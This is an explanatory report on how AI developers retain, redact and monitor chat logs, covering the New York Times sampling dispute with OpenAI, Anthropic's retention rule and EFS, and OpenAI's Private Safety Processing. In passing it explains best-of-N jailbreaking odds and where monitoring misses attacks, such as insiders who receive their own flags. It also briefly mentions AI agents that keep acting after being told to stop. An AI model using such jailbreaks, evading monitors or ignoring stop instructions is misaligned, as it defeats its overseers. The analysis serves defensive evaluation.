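Replacing deleted chats keeps the sample at 20 million, but it can hide cases if the chats people delete differ from the ones they keep. Suppose a million of the chats originally selected had been deleted and contained ten copied passages in total, while saved chats contained one per million. The original selection would have had 29 copied passages, but the final sample would have only about 20.

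If the deleted logs were like the others, replacing them would make almost no difference to the count. For the true count to be twice the observed one, the 1.73 million replaced logs would need to have contained copied passages about 13 times as often as the rest. That might be plausible if users chose to delete them, but it would be surprising if a processing error removed them at random.

The publishers argue that the error was not random and left the sample with too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. Copying could well be more common in those chats, because the model's input includes the text of an article. The public copy of the motion blacks out much of the analysis by the publishers' expert, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

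Investigators can limit this problem by exempting the selected logs from deletion on the day they choose them. If some logs still disappear, investigators can record each missing log's date, model version and use of web search, and report results for the original logs and the replacements separately. They can then calculate limits on how much the missing logs could change the results, which they can't do if they treat the replacements as originals.

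Neither a list nor an exemption would help with conversations that OpenAI deleted before the sample was selected. The publishers say these include billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, and almost all API logs. The sample is therefore evidence about saved ChatGPT conversations, but not about assistants built on the API, such as a pharmacy chain's.

### Nineteen billion redactions

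OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang asked how there could be more than a thousand in each log. The publishers quote her as saying that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". On 22 January 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, it produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say that even this version masks some of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search.

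This kind of masking especially affects news articles because they contain many names, places and dates. A tool designed to hide the name of a user's neighbour may also remove a senator's name from a copied paragraph, and an exact search for that paragraph will then fail.

Suppose a search counts a passage as copied only if it finds 16 consecutive words from an article. If the tool masks one word in 20 at random, any particular run of 16 words has a 44% chance of surviving intact (0.95¹⁶). A longer passage contains several such runs, and only one has to survive for the search to count the passage. For a passage of 29 words, the longest that one of the experts found, the chance of being counted is 73%. If the tool masks one word in ten, that chance falls to 43%. Of 20 copied passages of that length, the search would find about 15 at the lower masking rate and nine at the higher one.

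Real redactions cluster around personal details instead of falling at random, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller. Investigators could measure it by inserting known article passages into a copy of the logs, running the redaction tool, and counting how many the search still finds. If the search found 60 of 100 inserted passages, they could estimate that 24 copies detected in the real logs meant there were originally about 40. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

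The warfarin investigators should run the same test before they rely on de-identified chats. A tool that treats medicines as private health information might mask "warfarin" and "ibuprofen", and a search for bad advice would then find nothing.

### Did anyone compare the deleted chats with the saved ones?

In 2025, when Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, she wanted to know whether they differed from the saved ones. OpenAI offered the publishers two random, anonymised samples, one drawn from the chats it ordinarily keeps and the other from those chats combined with the ones it would normally have deleted. The publishers rejected the offer, which also required them to agree to end the preservation order.

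The mixed sample would have been an inefficient test. Suppose again that users delete 5% of their chats and that the deleted ones contain copied passages ten times as often. With 20 million logs in each sample, investigators should expect about 20 copies in the saved chats and 29 in the mixture. Chance could easily produce that difference, so investigators might miss even a large real effect. In a sample of 20 million deleted chats alone, they should expect about 200 copies. The mixture would work better if users deleted a much larger share of their chats, but the actual share is secret.

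Wang ordered a comparison, and OpenAI searched an extended version of its 30-day tables for it. The publishers describe this in their motion for sanctions, but the result is redacted in the public copy. Outsiders therefore still don't know whether deleted ChatGPT conversations contain more copied news than saved ones. The answer would be useful well beyond this case, since few developers have had both groups of chats to compare.

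### The fight over sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the logs. Besides the replacements and redactions, they accuse it of compressing tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. Compression is less serious than deletion, because OpenAI could still retrieve 20 million chats from the archive, but compression made searching the whole archive much more expensive.

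The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs as evidence, but to let the publishers use them to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. They also ask for their legal costs.

OpenAI replied in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), it also argued that the publishers had based their request on routine practices in a hard-fought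 case and had misdescribed events. OpenAI had answered some of the allegations in more detail in earlier filings and letters.

| Dispute | Publishers' allegation | OpenAI's position | Court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the logs | OpenAI said it couldn't search them, although it already had tools that did so | It could run simple searches of the last 30 days, but not of the archive | No public ruling on whether OpenAI misled the court |
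| Deletion after the May 2025 order | OpenAI took no steps to comply | It set some ChatGPT data aside at once; covering every product would take months | In February 2026 Wang called compliance "an ongoing issue" |
| The set of 78 million logs | OpenAI concealed it for nearly two years | It came from the same data as the 20 million, and had been open to inspection since April 2025 | Ordered OpenAI to produce it in March 2026 |

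The publishers' main evidence about searching the logs comes from Project Giraffe, an OpenAI project that studied copied text. They say OpenAI had compiled and de-identified the 78 million chats by June 2023, before any of the publishers sued. OpenAI told the court that it had used the project's analysis to try to answer a different but closely related question.

Both accounts of the technology could be partly true. A tool that searches 78 million unpacked chats might not work on 60 billion compressed ones. But the publishers say they had asked OpenAI to search each month's chats before deleting or compressing them, which would have produced a running count without unpacking the archive. OpenAI answered in May 2025 that searching even the 30-day tables for all the publishers' works was impractical. The publishers now claim more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and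 Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Incident investigators usually have an easier task. For example, a monthly search for chats that mention both warfarin and ibuprofen would need only a few words, and the developer could save the matches before the rest expired.

The claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order is harder to judge. The publishers base it on Monaco's testimony, most of which is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it was already keeping some chats in a separate database, but it could have done that and still failed to protect the conversations the parties later selected.

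The court has criticised OpenAI without accepting the publishers' whole account. In December 2025, when Wang refused to reconsider her order, she noted that OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million logs before refusing to hand them over. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never intended to produce them, and that neither possibility boded well for the company. In her March 2026 order, reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, she found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Monaco to testify, and that its lawyers' objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, but she put off a decision on sanctions.

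The July motion was still undecided on 4 September 2026, when both sides asked Stein to rule on the main copyright claims without a trial. The publishers are holding back their claims about OpenAI's copied outputs until the court decides on sanctions. If the court grants everything the publishers asked for, OpenAI will not be able to use its figure of 24 copies in 20 million logs, and the jury will have to accept that the copying was substantial. That ruling would not establish how often ChatGPT copied an article.

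## Can misuse be detected and reconstructed if the developer does not hold the data?

Automatic checks can look for misuse in text that the customer stores, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems for this in 2026. These systems help much less with model mistakes that nobody was looking for at the time. Counting those mistakes later requires searching old conversations for them, and under the new designs the customer will usually have to do the search.

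### Why Anthropic wanted thirty days of text

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made thirty-day retention a condition of using its Covered Models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026: three versions of Claude Fable, which any commercial customer can use, and three of Claude Mythos, open only to approved partners. Each Fable model has the same underlying model as a Mythos model but with additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

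Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request in a best-of-N jailbreaking attack has a one-in-200 chance of getting past the safeguards. After 500 versions, the attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). Checking each request separately may catch some of them, but it can't show that the same person has asked for the same thing 500 times.

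Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in which no single request looks alarming. Axios quotes her as saying that somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic also mentions thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials. They are hard to spot unless the developer knows what that customer's traffic normally looks like.

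To catch the misuse in all three examples, the developer must keep some information about earlier requests, but not necessarily their text. It could keep a risk score for each request and delete the words. That might be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, since a long run of suspicious scores from one account would stand out. Scores would work less well on Houze's example, because each question might score close to zero. If the developer still has the text, it can check both questions together later.

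By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as when an automatic system flags it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after thirty days, except when a conversation is flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

These limits could also hinder an incident investigation. A nurse's polite question about warfarin and ibuprofen probably wouldn't be flagged. Anthropic gives flags only as an example of a reason for human review, so it may allow other reasons, but it doesn't specify whether counting a model's medical errors is one.

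### The objections, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic had warned in a risk report that it could lose business because of the rule, and many customers objected. According to Willing, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breached privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This claim is too broad, because thirty-day retention can be lawful under the GDPR.

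Companies' contracts with their own customers were a more convincing obstacle. Anthropic reports that when a company lets another vendor hold its data, it has to notify its customers and update their contracts. The company may also have internal rules on how vendors store and audit sensitive material. A law firm could therefore have good reasons to refuse to let Anthropic hold its data, even if it trusted Anthropic completely.

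On 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automatic systems analyse a "rolling window" of this traffic for problems such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

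Customers can choose the three parts of EFS separately: their own storage, their own encryption keys, and review without Anthropic's staff. Investigators would need to know which parts a customer had chosen, because a company that chose only to use its own encryption keys would presumably leave its text on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for it, including fees for reading data and moving it out. Those fees suggest that text leaves the customer's account for analysis, at least in some set-ups.

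Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If so, one hospital might keep a year of conversations and another might keep only what the monitoring requires.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms that they will need people to review the alerts. This could be a lot of work even if the checks are accurate. Suppose a bank has a million conversations with Claude in a month, ten of which are part of an attack. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about 109 flags. Only nine would be real, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find out which.

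Sending flags to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen the bank's credentials, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but badly if the people who receive the flags are misusing the model themselves. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a separate alert to Anthropic for that case.

### How far had EFS got by December 2026?

Anthropic planned to start rolling out EFS in the autumn and hoped to make it broadly available the same season. On 24 November, Anthropic still wrote that EFS "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Customers could ask to join through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling it in does not guarantee access. On this evidence, EFS was not yet generally available at the start of December.

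In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR, mainly for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

The temporary arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's case for the June rule. In August the company called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests, but from September it let some customers use the same class of model with neither retention nor EFS. Its classifiers still check traffic in real time. Most of these customers are restricted to internal applications, which keeps out anonymous members of the public but not a thief with an employee's credentials. If such an attack were discovered later, investigators might find little or no text.

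### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. The customer's software sends a request, and the model answers it.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with the customer's keys.
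3. An automatic system examines related interactions together. It is meant to find patterns such as repeated attempts to get round safeguards, coordination between accounts, and attacks disguised as routine research.
4. If the system identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, without any of the text.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may share text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

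By November, OpenAI offered "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" in its API documentation. Customers have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The usual exceptions to ZDR still apply.

The third step is the hardest to combine with privacy. Encryption protects text in storage, but software that looks for a pattern has to read the words or something derived from them. OpenAI promises that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. Without the keys, an employee cannot open the stored files, but some program still has to process their contents.

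OpenAI's existing system for customer-managed keys shows how a program can do this without holding the main key. OpenAI encrypts the data with keys that it generates, then encrypts those keys with one that stays in the customer's key service. OpenAI never sees the customer's key, but the customer gives it permission to request decryption. OpenAI did not specify in its August post whether PSP works the same way. If it does, the customer's privacy depends on who holds the key, which programs can request decryption, and who can change those programs.

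Other techniques could make such a promise easier to check. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Remote attestation gives an outside party cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these methods can provide stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone, but also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

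Software updates are a particular problem for investigators. Suppose a customer has approved one version of the checking program and the developer wants to add a search for bad advice about warfarin. The new version would produce different attestation evidence, so somebody would have to inspect and approve it. If customers approved every update automatically, attestation would protect them much less, but if each customer took a month, some of the old conversations could expire before the search ran.

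OpenAI would also have less information than the customer for telling false alerts from real ones. In the bank example, OpenAI would see the category and severity rating of each of the 109 alerts but could not read the conversations to pick out the nine real cases. If it suspended an account after one alert, it would usually be wrong. It could wait for several alerts or ask the bank to investigate, but either would give a real attacker more time.

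### When OpenAI withdraws ordinary ZDR

If OpenAI withdraws ordinary ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it can apply either Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off") or Safety Retention instead.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Storage that the customer controls | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | OpenAI's systems |
| What OpenAI may keep | No text, apart from the exceptions to ZDR | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Flagged content |
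| Who at OpenAI may read it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Staff |
| OpenAI's condition for imposing it | Not applicable | Advance written notice | Advance written notice and a severe risk to investigate or prevent |

Safety Retention is the more useful of the two for investigating a suspected abuser, because staff can read what the classifiers flag. It would be of little help in the warfarin case, since a wrong answer about ibuprofen would probably not breach OpenAI's usage rules.

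Under Private Retention, OpenAI may also keep a sample of requests that no classifier has flagged. If OpenAI chose the sample at random, an automatic system could use it to estimate how often a common fault occurred, but the sample would be much less useful for a rare fault. A random 1% of the hospital group's traffic would include, on average, less than one of the group's 80 questions about warfarin and painkillers. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample in its documentation or explain how it selects the requests.

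Another court preservation order would also affect the two forms of PSP differently. Under Private Retention, the text is on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI already allows human review when the law requires it. It is unclear from the documentation whether this review would require the customer's help to decrypt the text. Under ZDR with PSP, the text is in the customer's storage, so a court might have to address its order to each customer.

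### Counting before deletion

A developer could also count what it needs while the text is still in working memory, then keep only the totals. For example, one classifier could recognise questions about medicines and another could judge whether the answers were safe. The developer would delete the conversations but record that on 12 March its model answered 5,000 questions about medicines, 60 of them unsafely.

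Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. A Claude model summarised each conversation and left out personal details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and Claude gave each group a title. Analysts could see what people used Claude for without choosing the topics in advance, and Clio hid groups below a minimum size. Anthropic ran Clio on stored conversations, but a developer could generate similar summaries before deleting the text.

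A daily count of questions about warfarin would have helped the investigators, who had only request totals for the first 24 days. If the developer had also saved the faulty model, it could have measured the model's error rate on test questions and multiplied that rate by the count. With 160 questions and an error rate of 25%, it would have estimated 40 wrong answers without reading the original conversations, provided the test questions resembled the real ones.

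But a total covers only what somebody chose to count before the deletion. On 10 March nobody knew that the model was giving dangerous advice about ibuprofen, so nobody had reason to count it. A count of all medical questions can't later be split into those about warfarin and those about hay fever. Clio-style groups might include one about drug interactions, but a summary such as "the user asks whether two medicines are safe together" would not show whether the answer was right. If only a few people asked about warfarin, the system might also hide the group to protect their privacy.

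Separate totals can't be combined later either. Suppose a developer knows that 3,000 of its 10,000 conversations were about medicine and that 5,000 used the faulty version of the model. Anywhere from 0 to 3,000 conversations could be in both groups, and the developer would know the exact number only if it had counted that combination at the time. The number of combinations grows quickly as the developer adds country, customer and search tool, and a very specific total can identify a person.

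Even a well-chosen total is only as good as the classifier that produced it. If a classifier catches a share c of the wrong answers and wrongly flags a share f of the right ones, investigators can estimate the true error rate from the share q that it flagged:

error rate = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a classifier flagged 700 of 10,000 answers as wrong. If it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones, about 570 answers were wrong. If it wrongly flags 6% of right ones instead, only about 120 were wrong. If the developer still has the text, staff can read a few hundred conversations to find out which rate is correct. Once the text is gone, they can test the classifier only on other conversations, where it may perform differently.

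Keeping a small random sample of full conversations would help with both problems. Staff could use it to test the classifiers and to look for harms that nobody had predicted. But a customer with ZDR may object to even a 1% sample if the conversations contain patients' records.

### One question from a ward, under four arrangements

The nurse in the earlier example asked on 12 March whether a patient on warfarin could take ibuprofen. On 20 April, after the pharmacist's complaint, the developer wants to search for other bad answers of this kind. The table compares what would happen under each arrangement if the hospital group had used no features that fall outside ZDR and, under EFS, had chosen its own storage and fully automatic review.

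| Arrangement | Who can search the old text? | For how long? | Can they ask a new question? | Whose consent does the developer need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | The developer | Up to 30 days, so until 11 April at the latest | Yes, if its rules on staff access allow it | Normally nobody's, within the contract and the law |
| Plain ZDR | The hospital group, if it kept a log | As long as the group keeps it | The group can | The group's |
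| ZDR with PSP | The group; OpenAI's automatic checks can analyse it | As long as the group keeps it | The group can; OpenAI would have to change its checks | The group's, to see the text |
| EFS | The group; Anthropic's automatic systems can analyse a rolling window | As long as the group keeps it | The group can; Anthropic would have to change its checks | The group's, to see the text |

PSP and EFS could help investigators more than plain ZDR, because customers have to store the text for the monitoring to work. They could also improve on standard retention, under which the developer would have deleted the nurse's question nine days before the complaint. But the hospital group would have had to keep the text for at least 39 days. If it kept the text for only 30 days, the question would have been deleted before the complaint, as under standard retention.

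The developer's legal hold of 24 April would not stop deletion in the customers' own storage. The developer would have to ask every affected customer to stop deleting, and some might lose several more days of text while their lawyers reviewed the request. The contracts could avoid this delay by requiring customers to pause deletion when the developer reports an incident. Customers might accept that more readily than a clause letting the developer read their data.

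To count wrong answers across many customers, the developer could send each customer the same search program and ask them to report only how many questions about warfarin and painkillers it found and how many of the answers were wrong. Using one program would avoid differences in method, and no conversation would leave a customer's systems. The developer could compare the size of each log with its own billing records. If a customer had paid for 5,000 requests but searched only 4,600, the developer would know that 400 were missing. It would still have no results from customers who refused to run the program.

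### Detecting misuse and explaining a fault

To detect misuse, a system need only recognise a suspicious pattern soon enough for someone to act, and it can miss some cases and still be useful. Reconstructing a model's fault requires a count of its occurrences, a suitable total to divide that count by, and enough of the record to find the cause. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), describes PSP as a way to detect misuse rather than a forensic record for businesses, and notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

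The distinction is not absolute, because some faults are predictable enough to monitor. OpenAI's post mentions AI agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop, and Anthropic justifies EFS partly by the risk that agents will behave destructively on their own. Developers could check for both automatically. But to check for the warfarin fault, the developer would have had to think of it in advance.

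A customer that finds the wrong answers may still be unable to explain them. The hospital group could count 20 errors in 80 questions, but it doesn't have the withdrawn model or its training data. The developer may have both but lacks the exact prompts. To test whether the hospital's instructions contributed, the group would have to send the developer those instructions and some of the questions, with patients' details removed. It might be willing to share 20 short questions but not its whole log.

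Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it. A large bank may be able to investigate, since it already has investigators and record-keeping systems. A small clinic might have storage for the records but nobody who could write the queries to search them.

### What have outsiders tested?

The companies themselves supply most of the public evidence about PSP and EFS. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail was not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September and now refers customers to that paper for more about Private Retention. Outsiders can use a white paper to judge whether a design makes sense, but they need access to the running system to establish whether OpenAI built it that way.

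Anthropic published praise for EFS from customers that had helped design it. Their comments are good evidence that the design meets their needs for privacy and control. They provide little evidence of how well EFS catches attackers, because Anthropic published them before the rollout began. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's August post gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Gogia considers this kind of system entirely feasible and expects verification to be the hard part. A convincing test would try to make the system fail in several ways. Testers could spread a simulated attack over dozens of sessions and several accounts, then measure how much of it the checks found. They could split the accounts between two customers, because neither company explains in its announcement whether its checks can connect activity in separate customers' storage. Other testers could act as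 a dishonest employee of the developer and try to read a customer's text.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Those assessments could include PSP. To test reconstruction as well, the assessors could plant a known number of wrong medical answers in a volunteer customer's storage, wait six weeks, and ask OpenAI and the customer to work out how many there were.
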